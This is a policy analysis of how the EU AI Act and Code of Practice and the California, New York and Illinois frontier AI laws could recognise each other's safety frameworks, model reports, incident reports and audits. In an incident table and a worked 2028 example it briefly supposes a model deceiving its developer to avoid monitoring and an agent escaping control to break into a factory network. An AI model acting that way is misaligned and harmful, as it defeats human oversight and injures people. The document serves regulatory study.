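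The Commission could reduce duplication without recognising US disclosures. Through delegated acts, it can change the computing threshold above which it presumes that a model poses systemic risk, now 10^25 operations, or amend the list of technical documentation that providers must keep, and it could bring either closer to US law. However, it must justify these changes by developments in technology, so it could not openly make them for the sake of a trade deal. It has no similar power over the duties in Article 55.

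A treaty could do much more, because the EU's international agreements take precedence over its ordinary legislation. Under Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the Council authorises negotiations, the Commission normally conducts them, and the Council concludes the agreement. Parliament would have to consent, since it shares responsibility for AI legislation with the Council. Any member state or EU institution involved could also ask the Court of Justice beforehand whether the agreement was compatible with the EU treaties.

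The Commission cannot avoid this procedure by signing a binding agreement itself. When it tried to conclude an antitrust cooperation agreement with the United States, the Court of Justice annulled the act in 1994 because that power belonged to the Council. In 2004 the court rejected a French challenge to guidelines on regulatory cooperation that the Commission had negotiated with American officials, because neither side had meant them to be binding. The AI Office could therefore probably sign a modest, non-binding memorandum with an American agency, but it could not use one to commit to accepting American documents.

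A treaty would also need a US partner that could keep its commitments, but the federal government could not easily guarantee how California, New York and Illinois would enforce their own disclosure laws.

Amending the Act would avoid that difficulty, because the EU can recognise a foreign regime unilaterally. The legislature could give the Commission a power like the one in Article 2(13), but with criteria for foreign supervision and a procedure for withdrawing recognition. The Commission could then recognise a single US state, or a federal law if Congress passed one. The Omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption, so the EU can amend the Act fairly fast. But that speed was due to the approaching start date for the high-risk rules, and Parliament would face no comparable deadline for making compliance easier for American AI companies.

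The Commission should begin with guidance, because it could start at once, learn from real filings which Californian documents are useful, and correct mistakes without having to undo a treaty. An amendment becomes worthwhile only if the AI Office keeps asking for the same small supplement to those filings, because that would be evidence that the rest of the European paperwork adds little. Full substituted compliance would still need an amendment or a treaty.

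### What trade law would require

If the EU recognised Californian disclosures, other governments could ask for the same treatment under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. Which rules apply depends on whether a frontier model is a service or a product. A company whose model answers users' questions online is probably supplying a service. Software inside a machine is easier to treat as part of a product. Recital 127 refers to the WTO's agreement on products when it discusses foreign assessment bodies. Models that people download are harder to classify.

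For services, Article VII of the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) lets a country recognise licences, certificates or requirements met in another country, by agreement or on its own initiative. It need not recognise every country at once. If it makes an agreement, it must give other interested WTO members an adequate opportunity to negotiate to join it or to negotiate a comparable one. If it acts alone, it must give other members an adequate opportunity to show that it should recognise their requirements too. It may not use recognition to discriminate between countries or as a disguised restriction on trade, and it must notify the WTO.

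Article VII of GATS may not apply, because it concerns the authorisation, licensing and certification of service suppliers, and AI developers don't need a licence to offer a model in the EU. If it doesn't apply, the EU's position would be weaker. GATS generally requires a country to treat suppliers from all WTO members equally well, and Article VII gives some legal protection to a country that recognises one member before another. Without it, South Korea could complain that its developers had to file full European documents while their American competitors did not.

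The financial precedents are less useful here than elsewhere because GATS has an annex on financial services but none on AI. The annex expressly allows countries to recognise each other's prudential rules, which protect depositors, investors and the stability of the financial system.

For products, Article 2.7 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) requires members to give "positive consideration" to accepting foreign technical regulations as equivalent, even if these differ from their own, provided they are satisfied that the foreign rules adequately fulfil the same objectives. This is another outcomes-based test, but members only have to consider acceptance. Article 6 is somewhat stronger on testing, requiring members to accept foreign test results and certificates whenever possible if they are satisfied that the foreign procedures give equivalent assurance. Members may first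 consult about whether the laboratories are competent. Article 6 also encourages them to negotiate mutual recognition agreements when another member asks.

Neither agreement would force the EU to accept SB 53. Responding to the next applicant would be harder for the Commission. China has several leading developers, and its government could ask the EU to assess Chinese rules on the same terms. A refusal could lead to a WTO case. The WTO's appeals body stopped functioning in 2019, but the EU and China both take part in an interim arrangement for hearing appeals, so neither could block a ruling against it by appealing to the defunct body.

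The Commission could defend refusing another country if it had published its criteria in advance and applied them to the United States as well. It could require, for example, that the home authority answer questions about individual models, protect confidential files and let European officials check its work. A condition unrelated to AI safety, like the one it set for the Swiss stock exchanges, would be much harder to defend. Guidance on "alternative adequate means" carries the least legal risk if it describes what an acceptable document must contain without naming a country, because a developer in Seoul or Shanghai could then use it on the same terms as one in San Francisco.

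## Legal routes in the United States for recognising EU disclosures

On August 11, 2025, while California's legislature was still working on SB 53, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom asking the state to recognise the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the Code. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) proposed that California treat a developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a framework like the Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI.

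Lehane argued that the Code already imposed requirements similar to those California was considering, so a second set would cause duplication and inconsistency. He also thought CAISI and the bodies behind the Code could do reviews that a state could not, including tests that need national security expertise. He added that Chinese developers were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit if those laws burdened their American competitors. The next day OpenAI (2025) published a summary that put agreements with federal agencies first and the European Code second.

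Critics replied that a company can sign the Code without following it. California could not check whether OpenAI was keeping its promises to the European Commission, or punish the company for breaking them. The Commission might also overlook a breach, particularly under pressure from Washington. A developer could keep a risky model out of Europe, sell it in California and still count as a signatory. Since following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, California would have given a signature more weight than the EU does. An agreement with CAISI was an even weaker substitute, because a developer can leave one at any time.

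The critics were right about signatures. Lehane had a better point about duplication, but his proposal would have saved signatories little work, because SB 53 requires less than the Code. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the bill as "very light-touch". OpenAI could more reasonably have asked California to accept the European documents themselves, if the company sent the state copies and complied with what they said.

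### Using European documents under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, has no clause on the EU Code, but it lets developers reuse much of their European material. A developer's framework must describe how it incorporates international standards, and the statute does not require a separate document for California. A developer could therefore publish its European Safety and Security Framework as its Californian one if it covered all ten subjects on the statute's list, including third-party assessment and the risks of using models internally. The statute also expressly allows a developer to include its transparency report in a longer document written for several jurisdictions.

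Using one framework for both the EU and California carries a legal risk, because California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its published framework. If a developer published its full European framework in California, some promises it had made to the AI Office might become enforceable in a Californian court. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise writing a shorter framework for California. California's legislature could remove this reason for writing two frameworks by stating that only the parts about catastrophic risk count as the Californian framework.

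### How the states would accept a federal standard

The recognition clauses in the California, New York and Illinois laws all concern federal standards. All three states use the same basic procedure, in which a state agency designates a federal standard and a developer declares that it will follow it (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). A developer that then breaches the standard also breaks state law, so the state can punish it without waiting for a federal agency to act.

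The clauses differ in what they cover and what they demand:

| State | State duties that federal compliance can replace | What the federal standard must contain | Copies of incident reports to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reporting | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | Not required |
| New York | Incident reporting | Equivalent or stricter incident reporting | Required, at the same time as the federal report |
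| Illinois | Any duty in the statute, including frameworks and audits | Equivalent incident reporting, risk measures and independent audits | Not required |

New York's requirement, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), is much like the CFTC's treatment of European compliance reports. The company writes one report, but the state still receives it. Developers must also still send New York their summaries of risks from internal use, because the clause replaces only the duty to report incidents.

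The Illinois clause is broader, as Wilson Sonsini notes, but it will be harder to use. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, a federal standard must meet every condition before it can replace any state duty. A federal law with excellent incident reporting requirements and no audit requirement could qualify in California and New York, but in Illinois it would not replace even the duty to report incidents. The Illinois agency also "shall" designate qualifying standards, while the other two states only allow theirs to. Congress has not passed a comparable law, so there is no obvious standard to designate yet.

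The states had a particular reason to defer to federal rules. A court can find that a federal law displaces a state law even if Congress never said so, for example because the two conflict. Morrison Foerster thinks the clauses make this less likely because they give developers a way to satisfy both governments. EU law cannot displace state law, so the states had no similar reason to defer to it.

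### What a clause on EU law would need

The closest attempt was Senator Bill Cunningham's Illinois bill, SB 3444. Its main purpose was to protect developers from liability when a model caused at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, unless they had acted intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, a developer had to either publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, or produce a substantially similar protocol and agree to be bound by the EU requirements.

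The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444) required developers that relied on a federal agreement to file a certificate with the attorney general, but developers that relied on the EU requirements did not have to file anything. The EU clause also didn't expressly withdraw protection from a developer that agreed to the requirements and then broke them. The bill therefore had the weakness that critics had found in OpenAI's proposal, and it added a liability shield.

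OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. The law professor Gabriel Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" in an interview for Munis's *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (2026). By mid-May OpenAI had disavowed the liability provision and endorsed SB 315, according to Capitol Fax's *It’s just a bill* (2026). These objections were mostly to the liability shield, and a legislator could still propose recognising EU disclosures without limiting anyone's liability.

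Adding the word "foreign" to the existing clauses would not be enough. In Illinois, the change would have no effect because the AI Act does not require an annual compliance audit. In California and New York, the state would have to rely on an authority it has no established way to question.

A workable clause would have to name binding duties in the AI Act, as the CFTC did with European swap rules, and not just the Code. It should apply only to models that the developer offers in the EU, since the AI Office may have no reason to examine the others. It should require the developer to send each European document to the state and the AI Office at the same time, and to tell the state if the AI Office opens an investigation or finds a breach.

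State officials will sometimes want to discuss a document with the AI Office. New York may already be able to do this, because its law lets the responsible office pass incident reports to "other governmental entities". The Illinois and California laws list only their own state's officials and agencies and the federal government as recipients.

Breaches would be harder to handle. If breaking the AI Act also broke California's law, the attorney general might have to prove to a Californian judge what EU law required. American courts can decide questions of foreign law, but the Commission or the Court of Justice could later interpret the same duty differently. The clause could treat a final Commission decision as proof of a breach, and let the attorney general enforce California's original duty until the Commission decides.

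The state would also have to choose which version of EU law to accept. In 1948 California's Supreme Court considered a 1920 land law that gave certain foreigners the rights set out in existing treaties. It held that the law had adopted a treaty with Japan as it stood in 1920, so the treaty's end in 1940 did not change the state law. The court also doubted that the legislature could give treaty-makers its power over future law. A clause that automatically accepted every later edition of the EU Code could raise the same doubt. California's agency could avoid most of this problem by designating a dated version and reviewing each revision.

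### Can a state recognise EU compliance by itself?

A state that adopted such a clause would change only its own law. States already give legal effect to many foreign decisions. Most enforce foreign courts' money judgments, and their insurance regulators rely on supervision in approved foreign countries. A state is more likely to run into constitutional problems if it makes an agreement with the EU or interferes with federal foreign policy.

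The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, and the Compact Clause requires Congress's consent for any other "agreement or compact" with a foreign power. But in an 1893 case about a boundary between two states, the Supreme Court said that only agreements that increase states' political power at the expense of federal supremacy need consent. The Court has said much less about agreements with foreign governments.

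California's carbon market is the most useful recent case. Since 2014 California and Quebec have accepted each other's emissions allowances, so a Californian company can meet its state obligation with an allowance issued in Quebec. The first Trump administration sued in 2019, arguing that the agreement between them was an unlawful treaty or compact and intruded on foreign affairs. A federal district judge rejected all of these claims in 2020, noting that California could change its own programme or leave the arrangement. The Biden administration later dropped the appeal.

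This is encouraging for AI disclosures, which would involve no joint market. But the ruling came from one trial judge, and other courts need not follow it. The state's safest method is to recognise EU documents by statute and keep any memorandum with the AI Office non-binding. If California promised to maintain its clause for five years in return for similar treatment from the EU, the arrangement would look much more like a compact.

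The Supreme Court's decision in *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) poses a different risk. In 1999 California required insurers doing business in the state to disclose policies that they or related companies had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. President Clinton meanwhile agreed with Germany that a German fund would pay compensation and that the United States would encourage claimants to use a voluntary international process. The court struck down California's law by five votes to four because the law interfered with the president's way of settling the claims.

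The federal government could cite *Garamendi* against a state that recognised EU AI disclosures. It might argue that the president wants the EU to weaken its digital rules, and that a state undermines this effort by writing those rules into its own law. This argument would be weaker than the one against California's insurance law. That law pressured foreign companies that the president had agreed to treat more gently, whereas a recognition clause would give developers an option they could decline. *Garamendi* also involved formal agreements with foreign governments, and in 2008 the Supreme Court held that a presidential memorandum could not by itself make Texas courts follow an international judgment. A speech or executive order criticising EU regulation should therefore not be enough to displace a state statute.

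A state acting alone can probably recognise EU compliance. But even a weak lawsuit could delay a recognition clause for years, and developers would probably keep preparing Californian documents until the case ended.

### The insurance agreement that changed state law

The federal government once made a deal with the EU about state rules on reinsurance, which insurers buy to cover part of their own losses. States regulate insurance in the United States, as they currently do frontier AI disclosure.

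State regulators traditionally let American insurers count foreign reinsurance as reducing their liabilities only if the reinsurer kept collateral in the United States for everything it might owe them. In 2011 states began lowering this requirement for financially strong reinsurers from approved countries, but European companies wanted it removed. American insurers objected that the EU's new solvency rules, which took effect in 2016, could subject their worldwide operations to European supervision because the EU had not found the American system equivalent.

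The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 lets the Treasury and the US Trade Representative negotiate a "covered agreement" on insurance rules that protect policyholders. The agreement must give consumers protection "substantially equivalent" to that of state regulation. The negotiators must consult congressional committees and submit the text to those committees 90 days before it can take effect, but neither chamber has to approve it.

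The United States and the EU signed their insurance agreement on September 22, 2017. American states would stop demanding collateral from EU reinsurers that had at least €226 million in capital, met a solvency test, accepted the authority of American courts and paid claims promptly. In return, the EU would leave supervision of American insurance groups' worldwide operations to American regulators, and its member states would stop requiring American reinsurers to open a local branch.

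The states had five years to change their laws. In March 2021 the Federal Insurance Office, part of the Treasury, was to start examining which state rules it might have to override, and it had to finish by September 1, 2022. It could override a rule only if the rule was inconsistent with the agreement and treated a European company worse than an American one licensed in that state. State regulators complained that the negotiators had largely excluded them. Their national association still rewrote its model law in 2019, and the states adopted the changes, apparently because they risked losing their own rules otherwise.

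A similar agreement on AI could bind California, New York and Illinois without separate negotiations. As in the insurance deal, the two sides would not have to make matching concessions. The states might accept the EU's framework format, for example, while the EU accepted audits done for Illinois. But Congress would have to pass a new statute, because the power it granted in 2010 covers only insurance. The president could not safely rely on an executive agreement alone, because the Supreme Court has let such agreements displace state law mainly when they settled claims against foreign governments or companies.

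Five years would also be too long for AI, because the EU could revise its Code more than once in that time, and the states would be adapting to documents that developers no longer wrote. An AI agreement would need a deadline of perhaps a year and a committee, including state members, that could update the technical details.

### Federal proposals and the voluntary accord

The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from June 2026, would give the EU a single American partner. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the draft would require large developers to publish frameworks and transparency reports much like those the states require, and to report incidents to CAISI. At least every six months, a federally licensed auditor with access to unredacted material would check their compliance and assess whether they were adequately controlling catastrophic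 risks. A European regulator could learn more from those audits than from a developer's own report.

The draft would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models, but only for three years. If Congress did nothing more, the state laws could then apply again alongside the federal one, and their clauses on federal standards would become very important. The draft's normal incident-reporting deadline is 15 days, which matches California's but is five times as long as New York's and Illinois's. Those two states could reasonably decide that the federal standard was not "substantially equivalent" to their own, in which case the EU would again have to deal with several American authorities.

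OpenAI's proposal changed between 2025 and 2026. In a blueprint published on June 2, OpenAI asked Congress to turn the state laws into a federal law that would displace them, an approach it called "reverse federalism". It mentioned that American companies had signed the EU Code, but it no longer asked for signing to count as compliance, at least in the provisions on a national framework. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate models before release but could not block their release.

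In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a close reading of the blueprint, Khan (2026) warns that Congress could displace the state laws before CAISI had methods to replace them. She suggests starting with the disclosure formats in SB 53 and the EU Code. That would be a sensible way to make recognition easier later, because developers could reuse much of the same document even before either side agreed to accept it.

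Anthropic proposed a stricter system eight days after OpenAI. As Khan describes it, the federal government would test models much as the FAA certifies aircraft, and could block or reverse a release if the model failed. The EU would then have an official American decision to examine instead of company documents, but it would have to decide how far to trust that decision, as EASA did with the FAA's.

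The measures the White House has adopted are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, executives of leading AI companies signed its Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge to keep their systems under control. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) notes that the pledge has no legal force. According to Reuters, the White House said on December 3, 2026, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

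Those standards could conceivably become a federal "guidance document" under the state clauses, which do not require the federal rule to be a statute. To qualify, their incident-reporting requirements would have to be at least as good as the state's. In Illinois they would also have to require equivalent audits, and a general promise to hire an auditor would not be enough. The audits may still be useful to European officials if the companies share them, but under a voluntary pledge the company's instructions limit what the auditor can report.

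### Washington's objections to European rules

The Trump administration wants other governments to regulate AI less. At a G20 meeting in North Carolina on September 1, 2026, its technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, launched the "Carolina Principles", which urge governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. At the same meeting, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, argued that European and American protections differ little in practice, citing American court cases and hundreds of state rules (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

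Virkkunen's comparison fairly describes where American regulation comes from, but it doesn't help much with recognition, because a court settlement reached after people are harmed is not a substitute for a risk assessment done before a model's release. The state frontier laws are much closer to European regulation, but the federal government has been trying to limit state AI laws since at least December 2025, when Trump signed an executive order on a national AI policy. Davis Wright Tremaine warns that the Californian and New York statutes could conflict with that effort.

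American critics of the AI Act also have a practical complaint. Nagrath (2026), of a Washington technology think tank, writes in *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* that seven of the 12 developers likely to have trained models above the EU's computing threshold are American and only one is European. The EU calculates maximum fines from a company's worldwide sales, including sales unrelated to AI. Nagrath wants the EU to simplify its rules and work more closely with the United States.

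That complaint supports recognition by the EU far more than recognition by American states. If the AI Office accepted American documents, federal officials could present it as relief for American companies. Those companies would also save some work if California accepted European documents, but federal officials could accuse the state of letting the EU write American rules. A federal agreement would probably have to begin with a European concession, though a state could act first under its own law.

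Congress is unlikely to pass a law soon that could recognise EU disclosures. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and unfinished bills lapse then. New York's law and the first duties in Illinois take effect on January 1, so at the start of 2027 only the states will have binding disclosure rules that EU documents could help a developer meet.

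## Comparing EU and US frontier AI duties one by one

A regulator that applied the CFTC's method to frontier AI would identify the purpose of each duty and ask whether the foreign rule achieves it. No regulator has published such an assessment, but two organisations have compared the rules. CSIS found that governments agree more about how to govern a model than about which models and dangers to cover. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compares the EU's Code of Practice with the Californian, New York and Illinois laws.

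The Code is easier to compare with the state laws than the AI Act, which sets out its duties in broad terms. For most of the duties, the answer depends on which side is doing the accepting:

| Duty | Could the EU accept the American version? | Could the states accept the European version? | What would close most of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | In part | Yes, if it is public | For the EU, the full text and a supplement on missing risks; for the states, publication |
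| Report on each model | No, it is too brief | Yes, if it is public | One full report, with a redacted version for the public |
| Incident report | Only when both sides require one | Only when both sides require one | One form, sent to every authority by the earliest deadline |
| Outside checks | Only as evidence that the company followed its framework | No | One contract covering both an audit and tests of the model |
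| Enforcement | Not as a replacement for its own | Not as a replacement for their own | Treating a breach of an accepted document as a breach of local law |

### Developers with nothing to exchange

The AI Office can accept an American document only if the developer has written one, and many developers with European duties have no American duty to write one. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, while the US state laws start at 10^26. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models were above the higher threshold and about fifteen were between the two. These counts are rough because developers rarely publish how much computation they use for training, but the group covered only by the EU is evidently large.

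California's duties also depend on revenue. A start-up with a very large model and annual revenue below $500 million must publish a basic transparency report, but not a framework or a summary of its risk assessments.

The thresholds could move closer together. According to AGORA's text of the statute, from January 2027 California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, taking account of thresholds in international standards. The AI Office can exempt a model above the EU threshold or add one below it.

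### Safety frameworks

To write a framework, a developer must decide in advance how it will look for dangers and what it will do if it finds them. SB 53 and the Code both require the framework to cover risk thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, and both require the developer to review it at least once a year.

The Code requires firmer commitments than California's statute. A signatory must define and justify the level of risk it considers acceptable, and describe the safeguards it would need at each tier of risk. California's statute requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" thresholds and safeguards, which a company could do in general terms. Many companies will write more than the minimum, so the AI Office would learn more from a company's framework than from the statute.

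New York may require more detail than the EU on some points. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles the same ten subjects that California's law covers, whereas the Code calls for a "high-level description" of the developer's processes. A European framework that only just satisfied the Code might therefore not be detailed enough for New York.

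The Code and SB 53 also cover different risks. Only the Code covers harmful manipulation, such as using a model to deceive large populations or important decision-makers. SB 53 counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", while the Code also covers models that help human attackers. If criminals used a model to shut down a power grid and directed it at every step, the Code would treat this as a cyber risk, but it would apparently fall outside SB 53's definition, however many people were harmed.

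The AI Office could accept a Californian framework if the developer supplied the unredacted text and a supplement on acceptable risk, manipulation and attacks directed by people. The Office would also have to check that the developer had looked for systemic risks beyond the four the Code names, which are only a minimum.

A developer can already use its European framework in California if it covers the ten subjects the state requires and the developer publishes it. SB 53 requires publication because the law is meant to inform the public as well as the state. The Code requires signatories to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

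### Reports on each model

EU and US disclosure rules both cover what a developer learned about a model before releasing it. In California, a large developer's transparency report summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It also gives basic facts such as the model's languages and intended uses.

The Model Report contains much more. Under the Code, drafted by Samwald and colleagues, the developer must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and identify conditions that would undermine that justification. It must include all relevant evaluation results, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. It must also describe how it expects to develop the model over the next six months. It may redact only what national security law requires it to.

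The AI Office could not accept the Californian report in place of the EU one. In a summary, a developer might report that its model had failed to help with a biological weapon without disclosing whether the testers had tried hard enough to make it help. A supplement with enough detail to settle that would be longer than the Californian report.

The states could accept the European report if the developer published a redacted version with the few extra facts they require. Illinois also wants summaries in a machine-readable format, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The public version would have to be ready by the release date. If a developer acting in good faith first supplies an interim report, the AI Office may let it send the full one up to 15 business days late, but the states have no such extension.

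### Incident reports

Incident reports are supposed to tell authorities about serious harm, or signs of it, while they can still do something. The two sides disagree about which events qualify, so neither could rely entirely on reports written for the other. Four examples show the differences:

| Event | California | New York and Illinois | AI Office, under the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves steal a model's weights, but nobody is hurt | No report | No report | 5 days |
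| A model deceives its developer to avoid monitoring, greatly raising catastrophic risk, but does no harm | 15 days | 72 hours | No incident report |
| A person dies after following a model's advice | No report | No report | 10 days |
| A model escapes control and seriously injures someone | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days, or 5 if it also caused a serious cybersecurity breach |

The EU covers more kinds of harm, including a single death and environmental damage, but the states cover a model that subverts its developer's controls before anyone is hurt, an important warning sign that the Code's incident rules miss. The AI Office might still learn about that through an updated Model Report, but the Code says only that the developer should finish the update within a reasonable time. Kodama and Chen (2026) point out in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that deception in a test designed to provoke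 it does not count as an incident in California.

New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines, or has enough facts to reasonably believe, that an incident has occurred. The Code's deadlines instead start when the developer learns that its model was involved. Illinois's enacted law also gives developers 72 hours, not the 15 days that CSIS lists. If there is an immediate danger to life, all three states also require developers to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

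When an event qualifies on both sides, a shared form would work well. The European form would be the better basis because a report under the Code covers the chain of events, the harm, the model's role and the developer's response, while the states require little more than a date, an explanation of why the event qualifies and a short description. Each authority would have to keep its own list of reportable events, so that a developer could not skip a European report on stolen weights just because California did not require one.

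### Audits and outside evaluations

Illinois will require an annual audit from 2028. METR calls the audit procedural because the auditor checks whether the developer published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. The auditor must also explain any material departures from the rules and recommend corrections.

The Code, by contrast, requires qualified outside evaluators to test the model itself. They must have suitable access, which may include a version with most of its safeguards removed. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searches early and cannot find a qualified evaluator.

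A developer could pass the Illinois audit by following a weak framework. It could also get an excellent outside evaluation of one model while ignoring its framework for the others. Illinois therefore couldn't accept a European evaluation in place of its audit. The AI Office would still need the tests of the model, but it could use the audit to check whether a developer had followed its framework, which the Code otherwise leaves the developer to assess itself.

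A developer could hire one firm, or two working together, to do both the audit and the evaluation. The firm would have to satisfy both sides' independence rules. Illinois forbids the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The Code says an evaluator must not depend financially on the developer, which could exclude a small firm that gets most of its income from one AI company.

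California and New York require developers only to disclose how they use outside evaluators. CSIS recounts that legislators added a third-party requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. Companies objected that the Code's third-party requirement went beyond the AI Act, while Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's working groups, argued that developers should not "grade their own homework".

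There may also be too few auditors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the 2028 start date gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has told officials to study a system of independent verification organisations, similar to the licensed auditors in the federal draft.

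### Enforcement

California can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois have the same limit for a first violation and can seek up to $3 million for later ones. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide annual sales, or $300 million for a company with sales of $10 billion. A state could bring several claims, but it would need a great many to reach that figure.

California's incident and basic transparency duties apply to every frontier developer, but the penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote covers only large ones. The AI Office should therefore not assume that a smaller company faces a fine in California for failing to publish.

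The states have a simpler case to prove in one respect, because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates state law, whereas the Commission would have to show that the company had breached the AI Act. But vague frameworks can be hard to enforce. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI said the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy.

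Both sides' enforcement powers began only in 2026, so an assessment made now would mostly compare the powers as written. Each authority should keep its own power to punish developers and treat a breach of any document it accepts as a breach of its own rules, as the CFTC does. The AI Office could then accept a Californian framework without relying on California's attorney general to enforce it.

### One developer and 29 filings

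Suppose the San Francisco company has annual revenue of $10 billion and trains a model with 3×10^26 operations. The company has signed the Code. It publishes a new framework, then releases the model in the EU and all three states in March 2028. If the rules don't change, the Illinois audit and framework duties will apply by then.

On June 5 the company learns that an agent running on its model escaped its operator's control, broke into a Polish factory's network and started a machine that injured a worker. By then the danger has passed. The company must report the incident to New York and Illinois by June 8, to the AI Office by June 10 and to California by June 20. It resolves the incident on June 26, so its final report to the AI Office is due by August 25. It also updates its Model Report, because the incident has undermined its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

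If each document that a jurisdiction requires counts as one filing, including documents the company publishes on its website, the year looks like this:

| Filing in 2028 | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the model meets the EU threshold | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety framework | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Report on the model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Updated Model Report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
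| First incident report | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Final incident report | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Audit report | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Disclosure statement about the company | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** | **7** | **9** |

The company makes 29 filings, not counting the disclosure statement that New York requires every two years, which the company filed in January 2027. The three state laws are so similar that the company can use one text for all of them, so it has to write only six European documents and nine American ones.

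Suppose the states accept European documents on the conditions described above. The company publishes redacted versions of its European framework and Model Report, with the extra details the states want, and sends the European incident form to all four jurisdictions by June 8. Nine of the 29 filings become copies of European documents, and the company must prepare the other 20 separately. It writes 12 documents instead of 15.

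Recognition in the other direction would save less work. If the AI Office accepted the Californian framework and transparency report, the company would still have to send it a supplement for each document. The company would make the same six European filings, although the framework supplement would be much shorter than a full framework.

The states could reduce the number of filings more by recognising each other's filings. If one state received the American documents on behalf of all three, the 23 American filings would fall to nine. Most of the duplication comes from the summaries of risks from internal use, which the company must send to three agencies every quarter. Recognising the European documents as well would bring the total down to 12.

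These numbers are a poor measure of the work involved, since a Model Report could take a team weeks and forwarding a quarterly summary takes minutes. But they do point to a political problem, because the company saves more when American states accept European documents, while Washington would find it easier to support the opposite arrangement.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do now

Large developers already reuse much of their material. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to comply with SB 53, and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. When it revised the voluntary policy in February 2026, it said it uses the compliance framework to address requirements in California, New York and the EU's Code.

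In September 2025, two months after the EU published its Code, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks it tracks under its Frontier Safety Framework, a general company policy. The change brought the framework closer to the Code on a risk that the state laws do not cover. Companies had been studying persuasion before the Code existed, however, so the Code may not have prompted the change.

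OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework and said it would handle those risks through other policies. That version covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that improve themselves. OpenAI signed the Code a few months later, so it needed to address manipulation elsewhere to satisfy the AI Office.

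The public documents suggest that companies start from one body of safety work and adapt it, but they don't show how much the confidential European versions differ.

This overlap is unsurprising, because legislators borrowed heavily from the companies. SB 53 describes frontier frameworks as an existing industry practice, and CSIS cites Oxford researchers who found that companies' published frameworks already matched much of the Code. CSIS adds that many of the same experts and companies worked on rules in both places. Bengio supported an earlier Californian bill before he helped write the Code, and Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, worked on both the Code and California's report on frontier AI policy.

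### Proposals for recognising AI oversight

One approach is a mutual recognition agreement for AI evaluators, modelled on the 1998 agreement on product testing. Criteria for choosing evaluators could start from the Code, which suggests qualifications such as a relevant doctorate or three years of directly relevant work, and requires outside evaluators to protect confidential information. The agreement would still need an American body to approve evaluators, which the federal draft would create by licensing auditors.

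Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), in which a new international organisation would certify governments instead of individual companies. It would set minimum standards for overseeing AI and check whether each jurisdiction enforced them. Participating countries could then refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified jurisdictions and restrict exports of specialised chips to those jurisdictions. The proposal draws on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits how well governments supervise their airlines and aircraft.

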